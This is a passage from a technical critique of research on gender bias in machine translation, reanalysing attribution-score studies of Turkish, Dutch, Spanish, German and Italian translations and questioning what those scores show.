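Sarti and colleagues tested a small MarianMT model that translates Turkish into English. They put 49 occupations, checked by a native speaker, into the template *O bir …*. The model chose "she" for only 5 of them and never produced a gender-neutral translation.

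Commercial systems of the period were even more one-sided. *Examining Covert Gender Bias* (Ciora, Iren and Alikhani, 2021) put 1,617 occupations into the same template and got "she" in 1.1 per cent of Google's translations, 1.2 per cent of Amazon's, 3.8 per cent of Microsoft's and 5.1 per cent of SYSTRAN's. The imbalance also appears in larger models. *Translate With Care* (Zahraei and Emami, 2025) tested translation from Turkish and five other languages with genderless pronouns. In sentences about leadership and professional success, Google Translate and a 2023 version of GPT-4 used masculine pronouns four to six times as often as feminine ones.

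For each of the 49 sentences, Sarti and colleagues scored *o* and the occupation at the step where the model produces the English pronoun. They used plain gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients, and merged the numbers for each word with a Euclidean norm, so the scores have no sign. If an occupation had several tokens, they kept only the first token's score, so the score for *bilim insanı* ("scientist", literally "science person") covers only the word for "science".

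They then ranked the occupations by each score and compared the ranking with US employment figures, using Kendall's τ:

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Here n is the number of occupations, C is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and D is the number in opposite orders. With 49 occupations there are 1,176 pairs. Identical rankings give a τ of 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated ones give a value near 0.

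In the base case, the researchers compared the attribution scores for the pronoun the model chose with how far the occupation was from an even split between men and women, in either direction. In the he/she comparison, they made the model produce both "He is a …" and "She is a …", subtracted the scores for "she" from those for "he", and correlated the differences with the percentage of women in the occupation.

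| Measure | Base case | He/she comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the English pronoun | 0.01 | −0.44* |
| Gradient: score of *o* | −0.16 | 0.23* |
| Gradient: score of the occupation | 0.25* | 0.00 |
| Integrated gradients: score of *o* | −0.08 | 0.11 |
| Integrated gradients: score of the occupation | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Gradient × input: score of *o* | −0.11 | 0.22* |
| Gradient × input: score of the occupation | 0.22* | −0.01 |

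An asterisk marks a correlation that is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

### The strongest result needs no attribution

In the base case, two of the three methods tended to give higher scores to occupations with a more uneven gender split. Sarti and colleagues see this as support for the intuition that the model relies more on occupations with strong stereotypes. The correlation is in the expected direction but weak. A τ of 0.25 means that the two rankings agree on the order of five in eight pairs of occupations, compared with an average of four in eight for unrelated rankings.

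The table also contains 14 correlations. With 49 occupations and no ties, any correlation beyond about ±0.19 is significant. Testing 14 pairs of unrelated quantities would produce 0.7 significant results on average. A standard correction for the number of tests raises the threshold to about ±0.29, and only the correlation of −0.44 is beyond it.

That figure comes from a behavioural bias test that uses only output probabilities, so a researcher could run it without computing any attribution scores. The figure means that the model's preference for "he" over "she" tends to be weaker in occupations with more women. For *teknisyen*, "he" was 46 percentage points more probable than "she".

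In the he/she comparison, the occupation's scores show no significant correlation with the employment figures under any method, even though the occupation is the only word that differs between the sentences and so must cause the differences in probability. The significant correlations are for *o*, which is the same in every sentence and carries no information about gender. Sarti and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the result supports "the validity of contrastive approaches in uncovering gender bias". *From Insights to Impact*, Sarti's (2026) summary of his doctoral thesis, makes a stronger claim, which the Turkish results don't support, that contrastive attribution can effectively identify biased responses.

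It is also unclear whether the contrast between "he" and "she" produced the −0.44, because the researchers changed the employment figure at the same time. In the base case, an occupation with 5 per cent women and one with 95 per cent count as equally uneven. A model that combines a masculine default with stereotypes might write "he" for both, with a high probability for the first and a lower one for the second. These opposite effects would cancel out, so a correlation of 0.01 is compatible with strong stereotyping. If "he" and "she" share nearly all the probability, the difference between their probabilities ranks the occupations in the same order as the probability of "he" alone. Correlating the probability of "he" with the percentage of women would then have given the same −0.44.

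Another problem with the attribution scores is that the Turkish study computed separate unsigned scores for "he" and "she" and subtracted one from the other. Contrastive attribution, as Yin and Neubig define it, instead explains the difference between two outputs directly. *Democratizing Advanced Attribution Analyses of Generative Language Models with the Inseq Toolkit* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2024) describes it the same way and gives the example of an English–Italian translation in which the noun "manager" matters to the choice of *il* over *la*.

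Subtracting the norm of the slopes for one pronoun from the norm for the other can hide the effect the researcher is looking for. If "he" and "she" share all the probability, the slopes for one are the negatives of the slopes for the other, so their norms are equal. Every word then gets a score of zero, however strongly the occupation affects the choice of pronoun.

The model's scores are hard to interpret. Integrated gradients gave the occupation word *teknisyen* a score 0.184 lower for "he" than for "she". Because the scores have no sign, this could mean that the word supported "she" or opposed it. The scores of *o* and *bir* were higher for "he" by 0.115 and 0.069, which add up to exactly 0.184. The scores therefore appear to be shares of a fixed total, so the score of *o* may rise only because another word's score falls.

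Sarti and colleagues say that they do not offer a definitive analysis of the model's bias and that the study's main purpose was to demonstrate the toolkit. They also advise against using Inseq's explanations in high-risk settings.

### Gradient methods that disagree

An auditor's conclusion from these sentences would depend on the attribution method. With plain gradients, the occupation's importance rises with the gender imbalance of the job, but integrated gradients show no significant relation on the same model and sentences. The methods also disagree in the he/she comparison, where the occupation has a higher correlation than *o* under integrated gradients and a lower one under the other two methods. With only 49 occupations, some of this disagreement may be noise.

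In the Turkish data, gradient × input gives almost the same correlations as the plain gradient, rather than those of integrated gradients. This is surprising because gradient × input is the same as integrated gradients with a single step. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) points this out and reports that the two methods strongly agree on MIB, a benchmark for interpretability methods.

The cause is more likely to be a change in the slopes between the baseline and the actual sentence than too few steps, since Sarti and colleagues used enough steps to bring the approximation error below 0.05. Maka and colleagues found such changes when they forced individual attention heads in a translation model to values between 0.01 and 0.99. For single examples, the gradient even changed sign within that range, although the total over many examples changed steadily. If the slopes in the Turkish model also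 change sign, integrated gradients would average them and could cancel out an effect that is visible at the actual sentence. Nobody has checked this for the 49 sentences.

In the 2026 experiment by Nourbakhsh and colleagues, maps from all three of these gradient methods helped the new translation system less, and less consistently, than attention maps did. The experiment measured the maps' usefulness rather than their faithfulness, so it doesn't show which method to prefer.

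### What employment figures can show

The correlation of −0.44 describes the 49 occupations as a group. In 28 per cent of the pairs of occupations, the ranking goes against the overall trend, so the result cannot establish that a stereotype determined the pronoun for any particular occupation. The correlation also concerns probabilities that users never see. A user would read "he" in 44 of the 49 translations, with no indication of how probable "she" was in each.

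Other words can affect the pronoun too. Ciora and colleagues found that the Turkish for "intensive care unit nurse" produced "she", but "a very bad intensive care unit nurse" produced "he". Across all four systems, adding "very bad" changed 38 per cent of the feminine pronouns to masculine ones, while 0.1 per cent changed in the other direction. The occupations and their employment figures were the same with and without the adjective.

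The choice of employment figures also matters. Sarti and colleagues used American figures for Turkish sentences, although women made up 47 per cent of the workforce in the United States in 2020 and only 32 per cent in Turkey. When Farkas and Németh compared Google's Hungarian–English translations with the majority gender in each occupation, 35 per cent were wrong by Hungarian figures and 44 per cent by American ones. Job titles may not match across languages either. Sarti and colleagues pair the Turkish *ressam*, an artist who paints pictures, with the English "painter", which can also mean someone who paints houses.

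Employment figures are also an imperfect measure of stereotypes. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues tested six systems that translated English into French and Greek, and found that the choice of gender correlated slightly but consistently more with people's perceptions of jobs than with employment. Most of the systems used masculine forms over 80 per cent of the time for French administrative secretaries, although more than 90 per cent of those workers were women. A weak correlation with employment therefore wouldn't show that a system is unbiased, because the system could have outdated stereotypes or a strong masculine default.

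### A Dutch pronoun that follows a Dutch noun

The other gender example in the Inseq paper is the single sentence "The teacher loses her job", which the smallest version of the translation model M2M-100 translated into Dutch as *De leraar verliest zijn baan*. *Leraar* is the masculine word for a teacher and *zijn* means "his", so the model made the teacher male even though the source has "her".

Sarti and colleagues used gradient × input to score the English words and the Dutch words already written. They then replaced *leraar* with the gender-neutral *leerkracht* and measured how the scores for *haar* ("her") changed.

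| Word | Score for *zijn* after *leraar* | Change in score for *haar* with *leerkracht* |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| teacher | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| loses | 0.07 | −0.02 |
| her | 0.21 | −0.10 |
| job | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| *De* | 0.06 | +0.01 |
| *leraar* / *leerkracht* | 0.13 | +0.18 |
| *verliest* | 0.18 | −0.03 |

The translation is wrong, although the scores of the English words alone would suggest that the model used the right evidence. "Her" has by far the highest score, and "teacher" has one of the lowest. "Her" probably scores high because *zijn* translates a possessive pronoun, whatever its gender. The other Dutch words show the same pattern, with scores of 0.20 from "teacher" to *leraar*, 0.25 from "loses" to *verliest* and 0.24 from "job" to *baan*. Because these scores are not contrastive, they mix the choice of word with the choice of gender.

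The Dutch noun *leraar* has a score of 0.13 for *zijn*, more than four times that of "teacher", so the English noun may have influenced the pronoun indirectly, by first leading the model to write a masculine Dutch noun. When the model wrote *leraar*, "her" scored only 0.09, about the same as "The", "loses" and "job". An auditor who looked only at the source scores for *zijn* would miss both the influence of *leraar* and the step at which the masculine form entered the translation.

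Replacing the noun provides better evidence than the scores do. When *leerkracht* replaced *leraar*, the probability of *haar* rose by 20 percentage points. The English sentence was the same both times, so the change must have come through the Dutch text. But the increase may not have been enough to correct the error. *Zijn* had a probability of 0.65 after *leraar*, so *haar* had at most 0.35 before the replacement and at most 0.55 after it. The model was also unlikely to choose *leerkracht* itself, giving it a probability of about 0.05, compared with 0.28 for *leraar*.

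Most schoolteachers are women, so the error doesn't look like an occupational stereotype. Sarti and colleagues suggest that it comes from a strong prior preference for masculine forms, and Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues' results for M2M-100 support this. When the English source didn't specify gender, about 97 per cent of the model's gendered French translations of occupations were masculine, as were about 71 per cent of those for stereotypically feminine occupations.

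## English to Spanish and German: whether the model uses the pronoun

The Dutch sentence about the teacher is a single case. Attanasio and colleagues computed attribution scores for Spanish and German translations of the WinoMT sentences, in which a pronoun shows the gender of one of two people. They concluded that models overlook the pronoun when they get the gender wrong. Their tables support this conclusion less strongly than the paper suggests.

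### Two instruction-tuned models

The study covers Flan-T5-XXL (2022, 11 billion parameters) and mT0-XXL (2023, 13 billion parameters). Both are instruction-tuned, meaning their developers trained them on many tasks phrased as written requests, including translation. The researchers gave each model an English sentence followed by a request to translate it. Both models translated European Parliament text somewhat worse than Marian, a dedicated translation model. Manna and colleagues later studied how newer models use the pronoun when translating into Italian.

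| System | Accuracy: Spanish | Accuracy: German | ΔG: Spanish | ΔG: German | ΔS: Spanish | ΔS: German |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XXL | 65.1% | 66.9% | 7.2 | 2.7 | 35.1 | −0.2 |
| mT0-XXL | 52.5% | 56.3% | 27.8 | 26.1 | 42.7 | 25.6 |
| Marian | 56.8% | 62.0% | 16.9 | 9.9 | 19.7 | 15.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 55.2% | 48.3% | 23.1 | 25.2 | 48.5 | 24.6 |

The researchers couldn't compute attributions for GPT-3.5 because its weights are not public. An appendix gives a second set of results for Flan-T5 and mT0. Most are within two points of the first set, but mT0's ΔS into Spanish drops from 42.7 to 33.8, so small differences between ΔS values may not be meaningful.

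Flan-T5 is the most accurate of the four models in both languages, but its low ΔG understates how differently it treats men and women. In Spanish, it gets the gender right for 87 per cent of men and 58 per cent of women, averaged over the stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. ΔG is only 7.2 because it is based on F1, which depends on precision as well as recall. The model rarely uses a feminine form for a man, so most of its feminine forms are correct, which raises the feminine F1 score.

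mT0 has a much stronger masculine default. Over both languages, it is right for about 90 per cent of men and 27 per cent of women. The study says that the models default to masculine forms even against female occupational stereotypes, which describes mT0 better than Flan-T5. In Spanish, Flan-T5 correctly translates 76 per cent of women in female-dominated occupations but only 39 per cent of women in male-dominated ones, so it depends heavily on the stereotype. In German the figures are 65 and 68 per cent.

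### Which translations have scores

For each translation, the study reports how much the English pronoun, the English occupation and the first word of the sentence, "The", each contributed to the translated occupation. "The" is a control because it carries no information about gender. The scores come from integrated gradients with 16 steps, computed with the model's numbers rounded to 8 bits to save time.

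The scores are not contrastive, so they mix the choice of occupation with the choice of gender. They are also unsigned, so they don't show which gender a word made more likely. Because they cover only the noun, they can miss a pronoun's effect on the article.

To find the occupation in each translation, the researchers had GPT-3.5 produce a masculine and a feminine form of every occupation, corrected the list, and searched the translations for exact matches. The list has one pair per occupation, so the search for "teacher" finds *maestro* and *maestra* but misses *profesor* and *profesora*. The search found the occupation in 64 per cent of Flan-T5's Spanish translations and 39 per cent of its German ones. The figures for mT0 were 70 and 49 per cent.

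The remaining translations have no scores, and they are not a random sample. Attanasio and colleagues attribute the low figures for German to synonyms, wrong translations and occupations left in English. The scores therefore describe only the translations that used the expected word. The accuracy figures reported beside them must also include the translations without scores, because they correspond to whole numbers of sentences in groups of 790 to 794, which together make up all 3,168 stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences.

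### Higher scores where the model does worse

Attanasio and colleagues reason that the pronoun should be the model's main source of information about gender, so a low pronoun score suggests that the model ignored it. The study's average pronoun scores are higher for women than for men in six of eight comparisons, although the models are less accurate for women in all eight. This is nearly the opposite of the pattern one would expect from their reasoning, in which pronoun scores are higher where the model is more accurate.

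Those comparisons are between women and men within the stereotypical sentences and within the anti-stereotypical ones, so they also compare different occupations. In the stereotypical sentences, the women are nurses and housekeepers and the men are mechanics and farmers. The table below rearranges the same figures so that each row compares "she" and "he" for the same group of occupations.

| Model and language | Occupations | Accuracy: "she" | Accuracy: "he" | Minimum effect of the pronoun (points) | Score: "she" | Score: "he" |
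|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, Spanish | male-dominated | 39.5% | 95.0% | 34 | 0.174 | 0.162 |
| Flan-T5, Spanish | female-dominated | 76.4% | 80.0% | 56 | 0.161 | 0.150 |
| Flan-T5, German | male-dominated | 68.1% | 80.2% | 48 | 0.254 | 0.149 |
| Flan-T5, German | female-dominated | 64.6% | 77.1% | 42 | 0.266 | 0.221 |
| mT0, Spanish | male-dominated | 11.5% | 94.3% | 6 | 0.201 | 0.189 |
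| mT0, Spanish | female-dominated | 36.6% | 86.0% | 23 | 0.203 | 0.177 |
| mT0, German | male-dominated | 21.6% | 91.9% | 14 | 0.199 | 0.165 |
| mT0, German | female-dominated | 38.9% | 86.1% | 25 | 0.244 | 0.210 |

In this arrangement "she" scores higher than "he" in all eight rows. A masculine default would explain both the higher scores and the lower accuracy. The model would probably have chosen the masculine form without "he", so that pronoun adds little. "She" counts against the default, and it can have a large effect even when the model still chooses the masculine form, as in the invented "mechanic … she" sentence. Attanasio and colleagues come close to this explanation when they write that occupations often come out masculine "even after making an extra effort to consider pronouns". That is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that the models ignore the pronoun.

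The study also reports higher pronoun scores for anti-stereotypical sentences in three of the four combinations of model and language, and interprets this as a sign that these sentences challenge the models most. Two of the three are practically ties. The simple averages of the printed scores are 0.162 and 0.1615 for Flan-T5 in Spanish, and 0.2045 for both kinds of sentence for mT0 in German. Only Flan-T5 in German has clearly higher scores for anti-stereotypical sentences.

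### What the accuracy figures say about the pronoun

The accuracy figures can show how much the pronoun mattered without any attribution. If a model ignored the pronoun completely, it would produce feminine forms equally often for "she" and "he", and its two accuracies for the same occupations could not add up to more than 100 per cent. Any excess is therefore due to the pronoun:

increase in feminine forms ≥ accuracy with "she" + accuracy with "he" − 100

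For male-dominated occupations in Spanish, Flan-T5's accuracies of 39.5% and 95.0% add up to 134.5%, so changing "he" to "she" increased the share of feminine forms by at least 34 percentage points. The increase could be larger because some errors are translations with no detectable gender.

By this measure, the pronoun clearly affects Flan-T5's output, by at least 34 to 56 points. For mT0, the minimum effect is 6 to 25 points. In Spanish, mT0 gets the gender right for only 91 of 790 women in male-dominated occupations, and it would do nearly as well on those occupations without using the pronoun.

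The attribution scores do not follow this pattern. In three of the four combinations of model and language (all but mT0 in German), the average pronoun score is higher for the group of occupations where the pronoun has the smaller minimum effect. The Spanish scores are also higher for mT0 than for Flan-T5, although the pronoun influences mT0's output much less. However, scores from different models may not share a scale.

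This comparison is limited because the minimum effects could rank differently from the true effects, and they include the translations without scores. They also don't rule out the narrower claim that the models ignore the pronoun in the sentences they get wrong. An error shows that the pronoun didn't determine the translation, but it could still have had some effect. To check, a researcher would have to swap the pronoun in that sentence and compare the probabilities of the two forms.

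### The control word

The average score of "The" is higher than the pronoun's in nine of the 16 groups, and the two are tied in one.

| Model and language | Sentences | "The" | Occupation | Pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, Spanish | male-dominated, "she" | 0.192 | 0.163 | 0.174 |
| Flan-T5, Spanish | male-dominated, "he" | 0.187 | 0.167 | 0.162 |
| Flan-T5, Spanish | female-dominated, "she" | 0.155 | 0.157 | 0.161 |
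| Flan-T5, Spanish | female-dominated, "he" | 0.142 | 0.166 | 0.150 |
| Flan-T5, German | male-dominated, "she" | 0.244 | 0.145 | 0.254 |
| Flan-T5, German | male-dominated, "he" | 0.218 | 0.164 | 0.149 |
| Flan-T5, German | female-dominated, "she" | 0.231 | 0.129 | 0.266 |
| Flan-T5, German | female-dominated, "he" | 0.209 | 0.133 | 0.221 |
| mT0, Spanish | male-dominated, "she" | 0.240 | 0.132 | 0.201 |
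| mT0, Spanish | male-dominated, "he" | 0.236 | 0.131 | 0.189 |
| mT0, Spanish | female-dominated, "she" | 0.203 | 0.143 | 0.203 |
| mT0, Spanish | female-dominated, "he" | 0.201 | 0.149 | 0.177 |
| mT0, German | male-dominated, "she" | 0.230 | 0.137 | 0.199 |
| mT0, German | male-dominated, "he" | 0.219 | 0.141 | 0.165 |
| mT0, German | female-dominated, "she" | 0.230 | 0.121 | 0.244 |
| mT0, German | female-dominated, "he" | 0.220 | 0.124 | 0.210 |

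"The" scores higher than even the English occupation in 14 of the 16 groups, although the model is translating the occupation. A score that ranks "The" above "mechanic" as a reason for writing *mecánico* is a doubtful measure of contribution.

"The" may have some real influence. It is sometimes the target noun's article, and the model may use the first position of a sentence for purposes unrelated to the word's meaning. But part of the score may be numerical error. A Euclidean norm can't be negative, so small errors in a word's many dimensions don't cancel out, and even an irrelevant word gets a positive score. This study used 16 steps, fewer than the 20 to 300 that Sundararajan and colleagues found are usually enough. The paper doesn't report whether the scores add up to the change in the output, which would show how large the error is.

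In Spanish, the control shows a clear trend, although Attanasio and colleagues say only that it shows none, as they expected. For both models, "The" scores between 0.03 and 0.05 higher in sentences about male-dominated occupations than in those about female-dominated ones, whichever pronoun the sentence contains. Those gaps are larger than the Spanish gaps between "she" and "he", which run from 0.011 to 0.026. The sentences about the two groups of occupations also differ in their other words, and in Spanish such differences evidently affect the scores at least as much as the pronoun's gender does.

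### A minus sign with two meanings

The most direct evidence for the study's claim comes from comparing correct translations with wrong ones. The researchers averaged the scores over each set and calculated the relative difference, combining both models and both languages.

| Sentences | Difference in occupation score | Difference in pronoun score |
|---|---|---|
| "she", male-dominated occupation | +5.70% | −14.23% |
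| "she", female-dominated occupation | +2.36% | −13.80% |
| "he", male-dominated occupation | −0.04% | −2.58% |
| "he", female-dominated occupation | −3.46% | +5.03% |

According to the paper's text, the two figures of about −14 per cent mean that the models relied less on the pronoun when they mistranslated women. But the table's caption says that positive values indicate higher scores in correct translations. Negative values would then indicate higher scores in wrong translations, meaning that the models relied more on the pronoun when they mistranslated women. The paper's main claim depends on which reading is right.

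The paper by Attanasio and colleagues has the same sentence and caption in the conference proceedings and the preprint, and its appendix gives no formula for the difference. The instructions in the paper's code repository, MilaNLProc's *interpretability-mt-gender-bias*, include commands for translating the sentences and computing integrated gradients, but none for this comparison. The question is therefore unsettled, but the repository links to the attribution scores, so anyone could settle it by sorting the translations into correct and wrong ones and averaging the scores again.

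If the caption is right, the evidence contradicts the claim that models don't use the pronoun when they make errors. It would suggest that "she" often had a large effect, but the default or the stereotype had a larger one.

Even if the text is right, "overlook" is too strong. Suppose the 14 per cent difference applied to Flan-T5's Spanish translations of women in male-dominated occupations, where the average pronoun score is 0.174 and 39.5 per cent of translations are correct. The pronoun would then score about 0.190 in correct translations and 0.163 in wrong ones. Both are below the score of 0.192 for "The" in the same sentences. A drop of that size can't show whether the model used the pronoun.

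Some of the averages are also based on few sentences. Only 91 of mT0's Spanish translations of women in male-dominated occupations are correct, and the dictionary search will have missed some of those. The paper gives no margin of error for any of the differences.

### Sentences with "they"

A smaller experiment indirectly supports the interpretation in the text. For the 240 WinoMT sentences whose pronoun is "they", "them" or "their", the researchers compared the pronoun's score when the occupation was translated in the masculine form with its score when the occupation was translated in the feminine form.

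| Model and language | Masculine | Feminine | Neutral or unknown | No match | Median pronoun score: masculine | Median pronoun score: feminine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, Spanish | 39% | 7% | 26% | 28% | 0.089 | 0.159 |
| Flan-T5, German | 27% | 11% | 1% | 61% | 0.136 | 0.177 |
| mT0, Spanish | 50% | 5% | 23% | 22% | 0.201 | 0.357 |
| mT0, German | 30% | 4% | 1% | 65% | 0.202 | 0.300 |

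The pronoun scores lower in masculine translations in all four rows. If the same were true of sentences with "she", where a masculine form is an error, wrong translations would have lower scores, as the text says. But the feminine forms come from few sentences (about 17 for Flan-T5 in Spanish and 10 for mT0 in German). Flan-T5 also always used feminine forms in Spanish for some occupations, such as nurse and receptionist, so the difference in scores may reflect those occupations.

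Attanasio and colleagues interpret the low scores as a sign that the models overlook "they" and default to the masculine. The outputs do show this default, but the scores add little to that. A feminine translation of "they" is no more faithful to the source than a masculine one, so a higher pronoun score in these cases can't mean that the model used the evidence better.

Two of the researchers, Savoldi and Attanasio, returned to gender-neutral translation with a much larger model in *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (2025). They and their colleagues prompted Qwen 2.5 72B to label each English sentence as gendered or neutral and then translate it accordingly. They scored the prompt with a different method, AttnLRP, which passes relevance backwards from the output to the input. Words such as "he" and "she" were often among the top contributors to the label "gendered". The source sentence contributed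 almost nothing to the label "neutral", which suggests that the model defaults to "neutral" when it detects no gender cue.

The model labelled sentences well but often used gendered forms after labelling a sentence neutral. The label contributed about as much to those wrong translations as to the correct neutral ones, so its attribution score did not distinguish correct translations from wrong ones. Savoldi and colleagues caution that they computed attribution over whole translations, which may dilute effects specific to the gendered words.

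### Choosing examples by their scores

In the 2023 study, Attanasio and colleagues also used their scores to improve the translations. They reasoned that a model would learn most from correct translations of sentences in which it normally neglects the pronoun. They sampled four of the WinoMT sentences with the lowest pronoun scores, covering both genders and both stereotypical and anti-stereotypical cases. They then translated the four by hand and put them at the start of the prompt, which requires no further training.

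With these examples, Flan-T5's accuracy in Spanish rose from 65.1 to 72.2 per cent; with four randomly chosen examples, it reached 68.9 per cent. ΔG fell from 7.2 to 2.1 and ΔS from 35.1 to 19.6. In German the gain was smaller, from 67.5 to 69.8 per cent, and ΔS fell from −1.2 to −10.4, so the model became noticeably better on anti-stereotypical sentences than on stereotypical ones. Random examples left German accuracy at 67.4 per cent and raised ΔS to 24.4.

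The improvement was uneven across occupations. In Spanish the gap between masculine and feminine performance shrank from 0.41 to 0.17 for appraisers but grew from 0.38 to 0.70 for farmers. Some of the gain may come from vocabulary. Flan-T5 had translated a female clerk as *el secretario* but wrote *la empleada* when given the examples. The researchers attribute the better noun to one of the examples, which contained the word "clerk".

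The comparison with random examples is less even than it looks. Every WinoMT sentence mentions a second person whose gender is unknown, and whoever translates an example has to choose a gender for that person as well. For the low-scoring examples, the researchers tried feminine, masculine and randomly chosen forms and reported the best result for each language, which was feminine for Spanish and masculine for German. For the random examples, they reported only the version with randomly chosen forms. An appendix gives the accuracy of every version:

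| Examples in the prompt | Second person's gender | Flan-T5, Spanish | Flan-T5, German | mT0, Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 65.6% | 67.5% | 51.9% |
| Random | random | 68.9% | 67.4% | 46.6% |
| Low pronoun score | random | 68.7% | 64.5% | 60.6% |
| Low pronoun score | feminine | 72.2% | 65.1% | 60.8% |
| Low pronoun score | masculine | 70.3% | 69.8% | 58.2% |

When the second person's gender is random in both sets, choosing examples by pronoun score doesn't help Flan-T5 in Spanish (68.7 against 68.9 per cent) and lowers its score in German (64.5 against 67.4 per cent). The reported gains over random examples, 3.3 points in Spanish and 2.4 in German, are smaller than the ranges across the three versions of the low-scoring examples, 3.5 and 5.3 points. The translators' handling of the second person, whom the test doesn't score, affected the results more than the method of selecting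 sentences.

For mT0 in Spanish, the low-scoring examples have a large advantage over the random ones on equal terms, 60.6 against 46.6 per cent. But the four random examples made mT0 perform worse than it did with no examples, so the advantage may be due to an unlucky choice of those four. In German, mT0 produced mostly empty translations or text in another language when given examples, and the study reports no results for it.

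Attanasio and colleagues repeatedly resampled the test sentences and found the published differences for Flan-T5 statistically significant. This accounts for chance variation in the choice of test sentences, but not in which four examples a researcher draws. Accounting for that would require several draws of each kind. The appendix describes the selection as based on the occupation's score instead of the pronoun's, which is probably a mistake.

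### Whether a useful repair makes the explanation faithful

The researchers treat the repair as evidence that the scores are reliable. This argument has some force because they predicted that sentences with low pronoun scores would make good examples, and the prediction could have failed. Scores unrelated to the model's behaviour would be unlikely to identify better examples consistently.

For Flan-T5, however, the comparison on equal terms shows no such benefit. Even a clear benefit would not show why the examples helped. The prompt contains four correct translations in the test's format, two of which include women, and these could help regardless of what the original scores measured. Random examples have the same properties and account for more than half of the published gain in Spanish.

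The repair doesn't show what the minus sign means either. If the caption is right, low pronoun scores are more typical of women whom the model translates correctly. The researchers would have picked examples that the model already tended to translate correctly, and accuracy would still have risen.

Prompts can also reduce bias without attribution methods. Sant, Escolano and colleagues (2024), in *The power of Prompts*, wrote prompts by trial and error for the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2. With five ordinary translation examples in the prompt, the model's accuracy on WinoMT in Spanish was 53.3 per cent. With five invented examples in the style of WinoMT, which had more women and more anti-stereotypical cases, accuracy was 49.8 per cent. Adding short reasoning steps to the invented examples raised accuracy to 65.0 per cent and lowered ΔS from 32.0 to 22.1.

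The examples alone did not help Llama 2, while random examples helped Flan-T5 in Spanish and harmed mT0. Because models respond differently to examples, it is risky to infer the cause of an error from the prompt that fixed it. Sant and colleagues achieved their gain by spelling out how to link the pronoun to a person, but this doesn't prove that the model wasn't using the pronoun before. It might have linked the pronoun to the right person and then given more weight to the stereotype.

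An explanation of one model can even help another. *Post Hoc Explanations of Language Models Can Improve Language Models* (2023) computed gradient × input scores on GPT-2 and used them to write rationales in prompts for the much larger GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. As the researchers gave GPT-2 more training on the tasks, average accuracy over seven tasks rose from 62.2 to 67.2 per cent for GPT-3 and from 65.4 to 72.7 per cent for GPT-3.5. The scores described GPT-2's computation, so they can't have helped the larger models by being faithful to them. They probably helped by identifying words that matter for the task.

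A stronger test of the pronoun scores would compare low-scoring examples with high-scoring ones, over many draws and with the second person's gender fixed. It would also compare the low-scoring examples with ones the model mistranslated, which a researcher can find without computing any scores. Attanasio and colleagues made neither comparison, so a list of the model's errors might have worked just as well.

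## English to Italian: attention weights compared with paired sentences

Attanasio and colleagues compared their scores with ordinary accuracy. Manna and colleagues instead combined attention weights with minimal pairs. Their 2025 study covers three dedicated translation models, and their 2026 study three larger language models. Only the pairs can show that the pronoun affected the translation, though the weights may suggest where in the model this happened.

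### An earlier study of two multilingual systems

Costa-jussà, Escolano and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, had already used attention to explain why one system gets gender right more often than another. They trained two multilingual systems on the same European Parliament text. In both, an encoder turns the source sentence into a representation for each word, and a decoder produces the translation from these representations. The shared system uses one encoder and one decoder for all four languages, while the language-specific system has a separate encoder and decoder for each.

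| Target language | Accuracy: shared | Accuracy: language-specific | ΔG: shared | ΔG: language-specific | ΔS: shared | ΔS: language-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 53.9% | 56.3% | 23.6 | 17.5 | 8.3 | 7.8 |
| Spanish | 51.7% | 54.2% | 24.8 | 20.7 | 5.5 | 7.6 |
| French | 45.6% | 45.8% | 25.0 | 28.5 | 0.1 | 5.6 |

Costa-jussà and colleagues conclude that the language-specific system is less biased than the shared one. It is more accurate on WinoMT in all three languages, though by only 0.3 points in French. But its gender gap is larger in French, and its stereotype gap is larger in Spanish and French.

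To explain the difference in accuracy, the researchers looked at the step where the decoder writes the gendered article. They multiplied each attention weight by the transformed value vector it applies to and took the length of the result. In 100 random sentences, the shared system drew more on "The" and the occupation, and the language-specific system drew more on the rest of the sentence. The rest includes the pronoun, so the researchers argue that wider attention helps the system find the right gender. But it also includes the second person mentioned and all the other words, and they don't report the pronoun's share separately.

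Another of their experiments shows why such shares are hard to interpret. They trained a classifier to predict the person's gender from the encoder's representation of "The" or of the occupation. "The" has no gender, so any gender information in its representation must come from the rest of the sentence. The classifier did better with the language-specific system's representations than with the shared system's. It did best with representations from a separate English–German system, which also had the highest translation accuracy (64.1 per cent).

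By the time the decoder attends to "The" or "developer", the encoder's representations at those positions may already contain the gender of "she", so the decoder can use that gender without attending to the pronoun. The attention weight on a position is therefore not a reliable measure of how much the word there influences the translation.

### Three translation models and the pronoun

In 2025, Manna and colleagues tested three translation models. OPUS-MT was trained only for English–Italian. NLLB-200, which they tested in a 600-million-parameter version, covers 200 languages. mBART was first trained to reconstruct corrupted text.

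| Model | Accuracy: all of WinoMT | Accuracy: stereotypical | Accuracy: anti-stereotypical | Minimal pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 42.6% | 55.7% | 34.2% | 6.1% |
| NLLB-200 | 57.0% | 74.9% | 47.3% | 30.2% |
| mBART | 60.9% | 76.6% | 54.0% | 38.5% |

The figures for all of WinoMT appear to count each of the 240 sentences with a neutral referent as an error, which would limit any system's accuracy to about 94 per cent. This doesn't affect minimal pair accuracy, which uses only the 1,584 pairs of stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences.

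OPUS-MT gets the gender right in 45 per cent of the individual sentences in these pairs, but it gets both sentences right in only 97 pairs. That number of pairs is far below chance, so a fixed preference for one form usually overrides the pronoun. mBART gets the gender right in 65 per cent of the individual sentences, and gets both sentences right in well under half of the pairs.

Most of the successes involve occupations associated with women. These occupations account for 82.3 per cent of OPUS-MT's successful pairs, 69.1 per cent of NLLB-200's and 61.9 per cent of mBART's. About half of all the pairs concern such occupations, so these shares can be converted into success rates:

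| Model | Success rate: female-dominated occupations | Success rate: male-dominated occupations |
|---|---|---|
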